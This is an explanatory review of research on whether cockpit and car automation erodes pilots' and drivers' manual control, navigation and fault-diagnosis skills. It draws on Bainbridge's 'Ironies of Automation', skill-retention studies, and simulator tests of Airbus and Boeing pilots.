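# Automation and the loss of navigation and manual control skills in pilots and drivers

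## What automation does in the cockpit and the car, and why skills might fade

Vehicle automation gives machines manual and mental work that pilots and drivers once did themselves. In an airliner, it now handles steering, engine thrust, navigation and much of the monitoring of the aircraft's systems. In a car, it handles route-finding and, on many newer models, steering and speed. The human usually remains responsible and has to step in during a contingency, an unplanned event such as a failed instrument or a lost position signal that the automation cannot handle or handles wrongly. Since about 1980, researchers have asked whether people who seldom do this work can still do it when they have to step in.

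Despite this worry, automation has a good safety record. ICAO's *Operational Implications of Automation in Advanced Technology Flight Decks* (1992), a guide from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, judged that the benefits of automation far outweighed its problems and credited it with part of the fall in accidents from human error. The guide also warned that equipment which removes small errors can make large ones possible. For example, a person can set a digital alarm clock to the exact minute but still be wrong by twelve hours.

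### One flight

Earlier airline crews measured courses and distances on charts and worked out times and fuel, and on many long routes a specialist navigator did this work. Today, an airliner's two pilots load the route into the flight management computer as a series of waypoints (named positions), with courses, altitudes and speeds attached. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the computer then calculates bearings, distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, detects its arrival at each waypoint, resets the navigation equipment and directs the aircraft to the next waypoint.

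Pilots still make nearly every take-off by hand. In cloud, a pilot without a flight director scans the attitude, airspeed, altitude and heading instruments, builds a mental picture of what the aircraft is doing, and works out how far to pitch the nose and bank the wings. A flight director calculates the pitch and bank and displays them, often as a pair of bars, and the pilot moves the controls until the aircraft matches. ICAO's guide called this "command information" and recorded an early concern that pilots would overlook the raw data behind it.

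Manual flying means controlling the aircraft by hand with the autopilot off, though other aids may still be on. Raw data flying is manual flying from the basic instruments, without the flight director's steering cues. A pilot can therefore fly manually often but almost never fly on raw data.

Soon after take-off the crew normally engages the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces, while an autothrottle sets the engine thrust. Early autopilots used gyroscopes and only held the aircraft's attitude steady. After the Second World War engineers connected them to radio navigation signals, and later to the flight management computer, which gave them a whole route to follow. ICAO's guide distinguishes an inner loop, the hand-eye work of controlling the aircraft, from an outer loop, the mental work of monitoring it. Automation began with the inner loop and has since taken over much of the outer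 one.

During cruise, much of that outer loop is navigation. Conventional navigation means finding position from ground radio beacons, charts and timing. A VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range) is a beacon that gives an aircraft its bearing from the station. DME (distance measuring equipment) gives the distance by timing the ground station's replies to pulses sent by the aircraft. Together, the bearing and distance fix the aircraft's position on the chart. A pilot working this way tunes each station, sets the course, follows a needle, notices when the aircraft has passed the beacon and sets up the next leg. It is hard to do any of this without knowing roughly where the aircraft is.

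An inertial navigation system needs no outside signal. It starts from a known position and adds up the accelerations and turns that its sensors measure, so its error tends to grow during the flight. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, give a continuous position from satellites. The flight management computer combines the available sources, and a moving map shows the result. Satellite signals are very weak when they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing).

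Planning a descent is the clearest example of mental work that has moved to the computer. *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) works through an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport. The aircraft is at 39,000 feet and must cross a waypoint called HARTY at 16,000, so it has to descend 23,000 feet. At 2,000 feet a minute, that takes 11.5 minutes. The aircraft covers 5.5 nautical miles a minute, so it must start down 63.25 nautical miles before HARTY. The computer's vertical navigation function does this calculation and flies the descent.

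A pilot who chooses the lower level of automation does a rougher version of the calculation mentally. The pilot might decide to start the descent at 75 miles, watch for that point, dial in the new altitude and speed, press a button to begin, and keep checking on the way down because the figure was only an estimate. The pilot then repeats the process for the next waypoint, at 6,000 feet and 250 knots.

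An instrument landing system transmits two beams near the runway, a localizer for left and right guidance and a glide slope for the descent. A pilot can follow them by hand or let the autopilot do it. Since the 1960s, autopilots have been able to follow them all the way to touchdown at suitably equipped airports.

Automation has also taken over some fault-finding. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer to watch the fuel, engines and electrics. The Boeing 747-400 has no flight engineer, and an alerting system monitors the aircraft, identifies many failures and recommends what to do about them. According to ICAO's guide, licensing examiners used to stress the ability to fly without automated aids, but after crews reported trouble learning the more complex systems, authorities began to require proof that pilots could use them.

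### One car journey

Drivers going to an unfamiliar address used to study a map, memorise a few road numbers, read the signs and correct mistakes along the way. Drivers who do this often enough in one city build a cognitive map, a mental layout that lets them take detours and shortcuts. Turn-by-turn navigation replaces the planning with an instruction before each turn. Like a flight director, it gives commands without the reasoning behind them, so a driver can follow every instruction and arrive without knowing which way is north.

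Cars can now also steer and control their own speed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, assisted driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away but must resume control (a takeover) when the car signals them to. Experiments on takeovers mostly measure the seconds around that moment, not how years of disuse affect driving skills.

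*Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), advises designers not to give drivers so little to do that they become bored, and to leave them something to think about at all times.

### Four explanations for a poor response

Suppose an airliner loses its satellite position at night and drifts ten miles off its route before the crew does anything useful. At least four things could have gone wrong with the crew, and each calls for a different remedy. The aircraft's track alone cannot show which one it was.

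Skill decay is the loss of a mastered skill through lack of use. To establish it, an investigator needs evidence that the pilot could once do the task and now does it poorly, even when the pilot knows the test is coming. Quick recovery is a further sign. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972), a review for NASA of what astronauts might forget on long missions, found that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the practice trials they had first needed.

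A pilot who never learned a skill can fail in the same way as one who has lost it. If the skill was never learned, the training record should show little or no earlier competence, and a short refresher should not be enough. Comparing pilots who trained on older aircraft with those who started on automated ones also helps. If neither group has practised lately and only the older group copes, the more likely cause is what the younger group learned.

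Being out of the loop means not following what an automated system is doing, and so being slow to understand and act when it stops. This can happen to a pilot whose skills are intact. The sign is that the same person is slow and confused when the failure comes as a surprise, but competent minutes later with full attention on the task. ICAO's guide describes a case from the early years of jet travel, when a Boeing 707 at 35,000 feet over Newfoundland lost its autopilot and began a downward spiral. The crew noticed only after the aircraft was well out of control, and recovered at about 6,000 feet. Skill loss from years of disuse is an unlikely cause, because airline pilots of that period had flown much less automated aircraft for most of their careers, and the recovery took considerable skill.

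Sometimes no usable fallback exists. The beacon may have closed, the aircraft may carry no receiver for it, or the driver may have no map and no phone signal. If a fully practised person also fails in the same position with the same equipment, lack of practice did not cause the failure.

These causes can combine in a single event, and everyday language does not clearly distinguish them. Aviation authorities use the term "automation dependency" for pilots relying on automation so much that they become unwilling or unable to fly without it. Inability suggests that the skill has decayed or was never learned, while unwillingness may only reflect a lack of confidence. In 1992, ICAO's guide reported that many pilots switched the automation off to stay in practice, while others hesitated to take over because they feared they had already lost the skill. A hesitant pilot with sound skills would look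 much like one who had lost them in the record of a flight.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that automation undermines the skills it depends on comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck.

A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable tries to replace them with automation, but has to leave them the tasks that can't be automated. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. Broadly, the operator now monitors the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, takes over or calls someone who can.

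An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of how much to move a control and when. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the process like a novice.

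An operator who is out of practice cannot act confidently in advance and has to wait for the result of each action. When a result looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Each clumsy correction needs another to undo it, which adds work. These problems arise when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual but has neither.

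In 1983, Bainbridge wrote that people can easily retrieve long-term knowledge of how a process behaves only if they use it often. They build this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practice does little good. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to acquire.

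The other kind is knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who must take over from a machine within seconds has no time to do this. This part of the argument is about being out of the loop, which would be a problem even for an operator with perfect skills.

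Bainbridge thought it was close to impossible for people to monitor an automated system well. Laboratory work on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The computer is there because it decides faster than a human and weighs more factors, so no human can check its decisions as it makes them. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the system can no longer compensate.

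Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on training.

Nearly forty years later, some of the people doing the job still saw it in a similar way. For *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) interviewed five navigators on two Norwegian ferries. Both ferries could cross automatically, and one could also dock itself. The navigators saw themselves as "backup", although only two used the word. The researchers also interviewed designers, who placed the navigator "in the loop" of a larger system.

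However, the 1983 paper assumed that manual skills fade with disuse without showing it. The studies of smooth and oscillating control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but did not retest experienced operators after years of monitoring. Psychologists had already begun to measure how skills fade with disuse.

### What people forget in four months

Aviation researchers most often return to a study by Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer, issued as a US Navy report in 1960 and as a journal article, *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, in 1971. The subjects were 26 male undergraduates at the University of Illinois, as Gardlin and Sitterley's abstract of the 1960 report shows, although later summaries sometimes describe them as pilots.

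The students had four hours of classroom teaching and then practised in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator. It was set up to behave like a single-engined military training aircraft, and its canopy gave no outside view. One group had five daily sessions of 50 minutes and the other had ten, and every session repeated the same mission. The students flew the mission again after a break of about 121 days.

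The researchers scored aircraft control by recording errors in altitude, airspeed, bank and heading every ten seconds, and scored procedures by marking each step right or wrong. They divided the procedures into static ones, done without flying at the same time; dynamic ones, done while flying; and emergencies, which came without warning. They measured the loss on procedures as the increase in a student's errors from the last training session to the first session after the break, as a percentage of all possible errors.

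| Procedures | Loss after 5 sessions | Loss after 10 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Static | 28.2% | 20.9% |
| Dynamic | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Emergency | 20.0% | 16.7% |

Aircraft control skills declined less, especially in the group with more practice. Students with ten sessions of training were measurably worse only at holding airspeed, while those with five were worse at holding altitude, bank and airspeed. Both groups needed two to four sessions to regain their earlier level, which was fast for the ten-session group but less so for students who had trained for only five.

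Casner and colleagues read the study as showing that hand-eye skills, once well learned, are surprisingly resistant to forgetting, while cognitive skills fade. They count as cognitive skills remembering steps, tracking which are done, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is abnormal. This list reasonably extends the findings of the 1960 report, but the report's scores mostly concern procedures, so the study is better evidence about checklists than about navigation.

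Other studies found similar results. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of skill-retention studies for the MITRE Corporation, describes a tracking experiment in which people kept a complex control skill almost intact for over a year, and their performance declined only after the fourteenth month. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Sitterley and Berge, 1972), a companion volume to the NASA review, reports tests of simulated spaceflight from launch to orbit. According to Gawron, continuous control declined only moderately until three months had passed without practice, while performance on procedures had deteriorated strongly after one month and dropped sharply again at four.

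It is less clear why people forget procedures first. Gardlin and Sitterley attributed the difference largely to how tasks are organised, and rejected the idea that there are two fundamentally different kinds of task. When a person tracks a moving needle, each moment leads into the next, but the steps in a list of switch positions are often unconnected, so the person has to remember their order unaided. If they are right, pilots should also easily lose the skill of keeping track of their position with VORs, since nothing on the panel prompts them to look up the next leg.

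Studies across tasks repeatedly find that people perform better after a break if they had more initial training, and worse if the break was longer. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) points out, however, that the older reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most with short breaks. That meta-analysis gathered 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports to treat the length of the break as a continuous variable.

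Gawron's review includes several tests of qualified pilots. In a 1973 study of private and commercial pilots, Hollister and colleagues found that pilots scored highest on tasks they perform on every flight, such as preflight checks and take-off, and lowest on stalls and instrument flying. The pilots' opinions of their own skill were unrelated to their scores. Another study found that commercial pilots' skills declined for about five and a half years after certification, but the pilots regained proficiency with 25 minutes of ground teaching and an hour and a half in the air. Among fifteen naval aviators who flew carrier landings in a simulator, those who had not flown for a year did only slightly worse than current pilots, and a second year away made no further difference.

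Casner and colleagues note that American rules reflect the same split. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone in visual conditions, but the limit for instrument flight is six months.

### Why airline pilots may be different

None of these people were working with an autopilot. An airline pilot who flies with one every week still has two opportunities to practice. Many airlines let crews turn the automation off from time to time. Procedures also require crews to check what it does. When the computer calculates a point for starting the descent, the crew should make its own rough calculation, and when the aircraft takes up a new course, someone should compare it with the chart. A pilot who actually makes these checks practices part of the cognitive work on each flight.

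Participants in the 1971 study also trained for only ten 50-minute sessions, a little over eight hours, whereas an airline captain may have thousands of hours of experience. Since initial learning is one of the strongest predictors of retention, the 1971 result could exaggerate how much skill such a pilot would lose.

The student study could also understate the loss, because the students were away for only four months, whereas a pilot may go many years without navigating by VOR alone. Frequent flying doesn't guarantee the right practice either, since following a flight director exercises manual control but leaves out much of the scanning and interpretation. Gawron's review includes a 1967 comparison of military pilots with regular flying duties and pilots who flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more deficiencies, especially in tasks that required them to process information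 quickly while controlling the aircraft, and the gap was wider for those who had flown only for proficiency for two years or more. A little practice had not been enough to maintain their skills, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### The case that automation preserves thinking skills

Automation should arguably help pilots keep some of their skills. Holding an altitude by hand takes attention. If the autopilot does it, the pilot can look up, think about the weather ahead, calculate fuel and plan for a diversion. This would give pilots practice in the skills that the forgetting studies suggest are most at risk.

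Bainbridge's own paper contains some supporting evidence. In one experiment, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot when they had to handle the many demands of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, apparently because the autopilot was handling them, and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency.

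Casner and Schooler tested the idea more directly. They had 18 Boeing 747 pilots fly the Kennedy arrival however they liked in a simulator, and asked every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly, or something unrelated. Thoughts about the wider flight made up 56% of answers with the higher level of automation and 29% with the lower level. Thoughts about the task at hand made up 27% and 50%. The freed attention therefore went largely to the wider flight, as supporters of automation hope.

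Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 21% of the time when the arrival was going well and 7% when it was not. The figure was 25% when they were not operating the automation. It hardly differed between the two levels of automation, but this comparison is limited because the pilots chose their own level and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one. The experiment recorded what pilots thought about during a single arrival, so it cannot show whether thinking ahead preserves a skill over years.

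### What each account predicts

If skill depends only on practice, pilots who rarely fly on raw data should still hold altitude and heading tolerably well, though less smoothly, and should regain that smoothness after a session or two. They should have much more trouble keeping track of their position by VOR and DME, remembering what comes next and recognising a failed instrument. Weak early training should make all of these skills worse. Drivers who have relied on turn-by-turn navigation for years should be worse at finding their way without it, even when they are not rushed or surprised.

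Bainbridge's argument predicts more damage to manual control skills. The damage should appear first in control movements that are too large or badly timed, perhaps while the aircraft is still within its limits. A simulator test that counts only large deviations could miss it. So could flight data monitoring, an airline's routine analysis of recorded flights for deviations from set limits. These records also contain little manual flying, because the autopilot does most of the flying on ordinary passenger and cargo flights. The argument also predicts that people whose skills are intact will have trouble when they have just been sitting passively, which for a driver means in the first seconds of a takeover.

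Of the three accounts, only the attention account predicts that two pilots with identical logbooks and hours on autopilot should differ in cognitive skills according to how closely they follow the computer's work. Casner and colleagues contrast pilots who keep checking the automation with those who "set it and forget it", and they examined this difference with sixteen airline pilots in a 747 simulator.

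## Simulator tests of pilots' manual flying

In that experiment, Casner and colleagues found the pilots' hand control mostly intact, as older research on forgetting would predict. Other researchers have measured hand control more precisely by recording how far the aircraft strays when airline pilots fly an approach without the autopilot or flight director. In the two largest recent studies, pilots with more recent practice did better on at least some measures, but total career hours mattered little.

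### How researchers score an approach

The usual test is an instrument landing system approach on raw data. The pilot watches one pointer for the localizer and another for the glide slope, and tries to keep both centred while holding the right speed. Marks called dots show how far the aircraft is from the centre of each beam. The European licensing standard at the time of these studies allowed a deviation of at most one dot.

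The simulator records the deviations, and researchers summarise them in three numbers. The mean error measures how far the aircraft was to one side of the beam on average, and the standard deviation measures how much it wandered. The root mean square error is the square root of the sum of their squares. A root mean square error of 0.3 dots can come from a pilot who flies exactly 0.3 dots high all the way (mean error 0.3, standard deviation zero) or from one who swings evenly above and below the beam (mean error zero, standard deviation 0.3).

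Some researchers also record the movements of the controls. A large jet responds slowly, so clumsy inputs may hardly show in its path.

### Short-haul and long-haul pilots at one airline

Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline's rostering department picked them at random so that confident volunteers would not skew the sample. The pilots included captains and first officers from each of two fleets, the short-haul Airbus A320 and the long-haul A340. Haslbeck, Hörmann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, later analysed the same flights in more detail and described the four groups. The figures are averages, and they include only landings the pilot flew personally.

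| Group | Pilots | Age | Total flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew an approach to Munich in a simulator of their own aircraft type, in light rain and gusty wind, with the cloud base at 270 feet. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. Automatic thrust still worked, but most pilots turned it off.

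A pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor of how far they strayed from the beams, and long-haul pilots strayed further. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than time since flight school, total hours or hours on the aircraft type did.

The 2018 paper gives average errors for subgroups within each fleet. Combining them gives an average root mean square error of about 0.12 dots for short-haul pilots and 0.29 for long-haul pilots between 3,000 and 1,000 feet. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the averages were 0.15 and 0.29. From 270 to 50 feet, where pilots could see the runway, they were 0.42 and 0.65.

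Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, had already compared the two most different groups, 30 short-haul first officers and 27 long-haul captains. The effect sizes for overall deviation were 0.73 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 0.5 conventionally counts as large. The study was part of the same research programme at what appears to be the same airline, so it is not an independent confirmation.

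That earlier comparison could not separate the effects of practice and age, because the captains were 20 years older on average. The four-group design separates them better. The short-haul captains were about seven years older than the long-haul first officers and had been out of flight school six years longer. If age or time since training were the main cause, rank should have mattered more than fleet.

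### How much practice the landings give

A short-haul pilot who makes 16.5 landings a month would make 198 a year, and a long-haul pilot who makes 2.5 a month would make 30. The amount of manual flying depends on when the pilot disconnects the autopilot, so the minutes per landing below are assumptions based on the simulator times. Those were about four minutes from 3,000 feet to 50 feet and a little over one minute from 1,000 feet.

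| Assumed manual flying per landing | Short-haul pilot, per year | Long-haul pilot, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (autopilot off at 3,000 feet) | 13.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1.5 minutes (autopilot off at about 1,000 feet) | 5 hours | 45 minutes |

The short-haul pilot gets 6.6 times as much practice in either case. On the lower assumption, two months of landings give a long-haul pilot about as much hand flying as the eight minutes in the Munich test. Take-offs add some practice for both, but pilots fly many take-offs and landings with the flight director on, so the time on raw data is probably much shorter.

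### What the pilots did with the stick

An Airbus pilot controls pitch and roll with a small sidestick. Instructors recommend moving it along one axis at a time, because the flight control computers compensate for the lift lost in a turn. Moving it along both axes at once is more work and makes it harder to see what each input did. The title of *Stirring the Pot* refers to this two-axis movement.

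Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul captains moved the stick along both axes 28% of the time and short-haul first officers 30%. Long-haul captains did so 47% of the time and long-haul first officers 46%. Long-haul pilots also made larger movements. Setting aside variation due to the other factors, fleet accounted for 28% of the variation in the size of roll inputs and 20% of the variation in the size of pitch inputs. Rank accounted for 4% for roll and had no significant effect for pitch.

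Short-haul pilots more often kept correcting back towards the glide slope, while long-haul pilots were more likely to leave a small, steady offset alone. Pilots who kept correcting generally stayed closer to the beams, although the difference was statistically significant only below 270 feet. Haslbeck and colleagues suggest that long-haul pilots may tolerate an offset to save effort, since manual flying takes more of their attention.

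Bainbridge's argument predicts this kind of change, with control movements becoming too large or badly timed. However, the A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320 and less agile, and Haslbeck and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of practice and aircraft type on the stick inputs. Captains and first officers in the same fleet used the stick in almost the same way despite their very different experience. Similar recent practice could explain this, but so could flying the same aircraft.

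### Recent practice against career experience

For the tests in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Matthew Ebbatson avoided the problem of aircraft type by recruiting 66 pilots who all flew the Boeing 737 for one mainly short-haul airline. They had between 500 and 17,900 hours of commercial flying. In the previous month, they had flown an average of 25 flights but only three extended manual approaches, in which the pilot disconnected the autopilot before or shortly after the start of the final approach.

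The task was harder than the Munich one. The right engine was shut down, and the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust were all unavailable. Pilots had to slow the aircraft, intercept the localizer and follow the beams down in a crosswind. The cloud was lower than reported, so they had to abandon the landing and climb away on one engine.

Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held a steadier airspeed while descending. The correlation between the number of approaches and the variation in speed was −0.44, which corresponds to roughly a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed variation. Recent practice did not correlate significantly with how well pilots held the localizer or glide slope, the measures on which the Airbus fleets differed.

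Pilots with more years of experience on less automated aircraft did not fly more accurately on any measure of path or speed, but they made gentler control movements, especially on the rudder during the single-engine climb.

Ebbatson concluded in a thesis that recent practice matters more than career experience, and Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues published the work in a journal as *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (2010). The thesis lists twelve significant correlations for recent practice and six for career manual flying, but the two lists seem to use different tests. A correlation of −0.38 has a p-value of 0.005 in the first list and 0.010 in the second, which suggests a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter two-sided test for career experience. Under the two-sided test, only about five of the twelve would remain significant,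 including the link with airspeed, which is the best evidence in the thesis that recent practice matters.

Even that link could arise because pilots who already fly well by hand choose to disconnect the autopilot more often.

### Pilots who rated themselves highly

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) describes a test of 30 US airline pilots. They flew a take-off, an engine failure during take-off, an instrument landing approach, a holding pattern and a missed approach. They had no briefing on the manoeuvres and no flight director, automatic thrust or map display. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. Grade 4 meant the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate, 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, and 2 meant major deviations lasting more than ten seconds.

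The average grade was below 4 on each of the five manoeuvres. Take-offs scored highest, at 3.2, and holding patterns lowest, at under 2.4. Airline pilots almost never fly a holding pattern on raw data, and doing so requires them to keep track of position and timing while controlling the aircraft. The low score may therefore reflect poor navigation more than poor manual control.

All 30 pilots agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data, and 53% strongly agreed. Gillen calls this a false sense of confidence. But 79% also agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined, and completing a manoeuvre is easier than flying it to certificate standard.

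Gillen compared 12 wide-body pilots with 18 narrow-body pilots and found no significant difference. This does not fit well with the explanation based on landings, since narrow-body pilots might make 12 to 15 landings in a typical 20-hour assignment, while wide-body pilots might make two. A sample of 30 should probably have been enough to show a gap as large as the one between the Airbus fleets, although a five-point scale can miss differences that a simulator recording would detect. The wide-body pilots also had more experience on older aircraft, which may have offset their lack of recent landings.

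### Too few landings or too much automation

The subtitle of *Flying the Needles* attributes a decline in pilots' skills to flight deck automation, but the comparison between fleets does not isolate the effect of automation. How much manual practice pilots get on approaches depends on how many landings they make and how long they fly by hand in each. The airline's routes largely determine the number of landings, while automation, company policy and the pilots' own choices determine the time spent flying by hand. The A320 and A340 have very similar cockpits and automation, and the main known difference in their pilots' manual practice was the number of landings.

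Ebbatson's study comes closer to testing the second number, because it counted the approaches in which pilots turned the autopilot off early. But it did not adjust for how many flights each pilot had made, and pilots who flew more had more chances to practise.

The most direct comparison of cockpits is Patrick Veillette's *Differences in Aircrew Manual Skills in Automated and Conventional Flight Decks* (1995). It compared airline pilots of two versions of the same basic jet, one with traditional instruments and little automation, the other with electronic displays and sophisticated automation. On a course-tracking task and an instrument approach in a simulator, the pilots of the automated version strayed significantly further. Ebbatson points out that Veillette had no detailed record of each pilot's experience and assumed that everyone in the automated group had done the same amount of recent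 hand flying. That assumption was probably wrong, because their scores varied widely.

The best-supported finding is therefore that pilots who make few landings fly less accurately, though aircraft type may explain part of the difference. There is also some evidence that automation itself weakens manual flying, but it comes only from Veillette's thinly documented groups and Ebbatson's airspeed result.

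### Less precise or dangerous

Most of the deviations were small. On the Airbus display, one dot of glide slope deviation is about 0.4 degrees. On a standard three-degree approach, that is roughly 130 feet of height when the aircraft is at 1,000 feet and 36 feet at 270 feet. Between those heights, long-haul pilots were off by an average of 0.3 to 0.4 dots, or about 40 to 55 feet at the top and 11 to 15 feet at the bottom. Short-haul pilots were off by about half that. Neither error would normally endanger an aircraft.

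In the 57-pilot comparison, seven of the 27 long-haul captains exceeded the one-dot limit at some point, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. This would have made them fail that part of a licence test. Because only nine pilots exceeded the limit, the difference in failures is much less certain than the difference in average accuracy. The two groups' recent simulator training also differed, as the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying, while the captains had spent more time on operational decisions.

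Ebbatson's examiners rated 22% of the Boeing 737 pilots as tolerable but noticeably weaker than the rest. None of the participants had failed the licence check they took just before the experiment.

Poor speed control is more worrying than a slightly wide path, because an aircraft that is too slow near the ground has little margin for error. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 approach to East Midlands airport in England in which the crew turned off the flight director after drifting slightly high. The pilot could not stabilise the approach using raw instrument data and let the speed fall too far, and the tail struck the runway on landing. The investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft.

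Simulator tests may also overstate pilots' skill. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a Halldale trade report from December 2025, quotes a training specialist who calls simulator practice "very forgiving" and points to the weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise of real flights. The German researchers reproduced some of these conditions in the 57-pilot study. Each pilot flew a 45-minute scenario during the night, designed to resemble an early-morning landing at the end of a longer flight, with air traffic control on the radio.

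### The missing before-and-after test

These researchers compared different pilots at one point in time. None of them tested the same pilots before and after a long period with little manual flying, so they did not observe anyone's skill fading.

The Airbus pilots are still more likely to have lost their manual flying skills than never to have learned them. All of them held airline licences, and Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues describe the A320 and A340 as successive steps in a pilot's career, so many of the long-haul pilots had probably once landed as often as their short-haul colleagues. Inattention is a weaker explanation, because the pilots were flying by hand for several minutes, not reacting to a sudden failure. Haslbeck and Hörmann were confident enough that skills had decayed to recommend remedies such as letting long-haul pilots also fly short-haul routes.

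No one seems to have repeated the airline experiments since. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) still relies on the 2010 and 2016 papers as evidence linking recent practice to manual skill, and describes both as observational. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, also draws on older experiments. Two simulator studies from 2026 used instrument approaches, but *Multimodal workload assessment during simulator-based instrument flight training* covers student pilots, and *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* examines where pilots look when flying a simulated Cessna.

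Ebbatson proposed testing pilots repeatedly as they move from less automated aircraft to highly automated ones. An airline could study the effect of fewer landings by testing pilots just before they transfer from short-haul to long-haul flying and again a year later in the same simulator.

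## Simulator tests of pilots' navigation and fault diagnosis

A pilot flying without the computers has to hold the aircraft steady and know where it is, what comes next on the chart and whether the instruments are reading correctly. Casner and colleagues tested these mental skills in the same 747 experiment in which they found hand control mostly intact. Fifteen of their 16 pilots made at least one significant navigation error, and 12 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. The study had no comparison group and no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it is hard to tell how many of these errors came from lost skill.

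### How the 747 experiment worked

The seven captains and nine first officers flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the past year, and had spent 73% of their total flight time in aircraft with a flight management computer. Before the test, they answered questions about their training and practice.

| Skill | Had considerable initial training | Practise it at least sometimes |
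|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand with the flight director on | Not asked | 11 of 16 |
| Raw data flying | 16 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Navigating by VOR | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Dealing with puzzling instrument readings | 13 of 16 | 7 of 16, in their airline's recurrent training |

The pilots reported that they had nearly all learned the old skills but had mostly stopped using them. The clearest case was VOR navigation, which all 16 had trained in and none had kept practicing.

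Each pilot spent about five hours at a NASA simulator centre, flying around Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. Another 747 pilot, working with the researchers, sat in the other seat. This copilot did routine tasks on request but, unlike a real copilot, did not point out problems or suggest solutions, so the participants had to catch their own mistakes.

In the first part, the pilots followed a route stored in the flight management computer at three levels of automation. At the highest level they used the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle. At the middle level they flew by hand but kept the flight director and autothrottle. At the lowest level they flew by hand on raw data and set the thrust themselves. In the second part they flew without the flight management computer and its map, and in the third they dealt with instrument failures.

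The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course pointer reached the end of its scale.

### Speed control in the missed approach

The pilots made very few large errors when flying the approach by hand. On raw data, one of the 16 strayed fully off the localizer and two strayed off the glide slope, and they quickly recognised the problem and abandoned the approach. With the flight director on, no pilot strayed that far from either.

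This seems to conflict with the Airbus studies, in which long-haul pilots flew clearly less accurately than short-haul pilots. Much of the discrepancy comes from how the studies scored errors. The two Airbus groups differed by fractions of a dot, while Casner and colleagues counted only full-scale errors, so a pilot's deviation from the beam could double without affecting the score.

Even on this coarse scale, the pilots had trouble with speed during the missed approach, when they gave up the landing and climbed away. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when flying on raw data and 2 of 32 when flying by hand with the flight director, an odds ratio of 9.

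The paper's text gives the opposite result, with more speed errors when the flight director was on. The table is almost certainly right, because the paper then explains that this hectic phase of flight overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and manual control, which makes sense only if they did worse on raw data.

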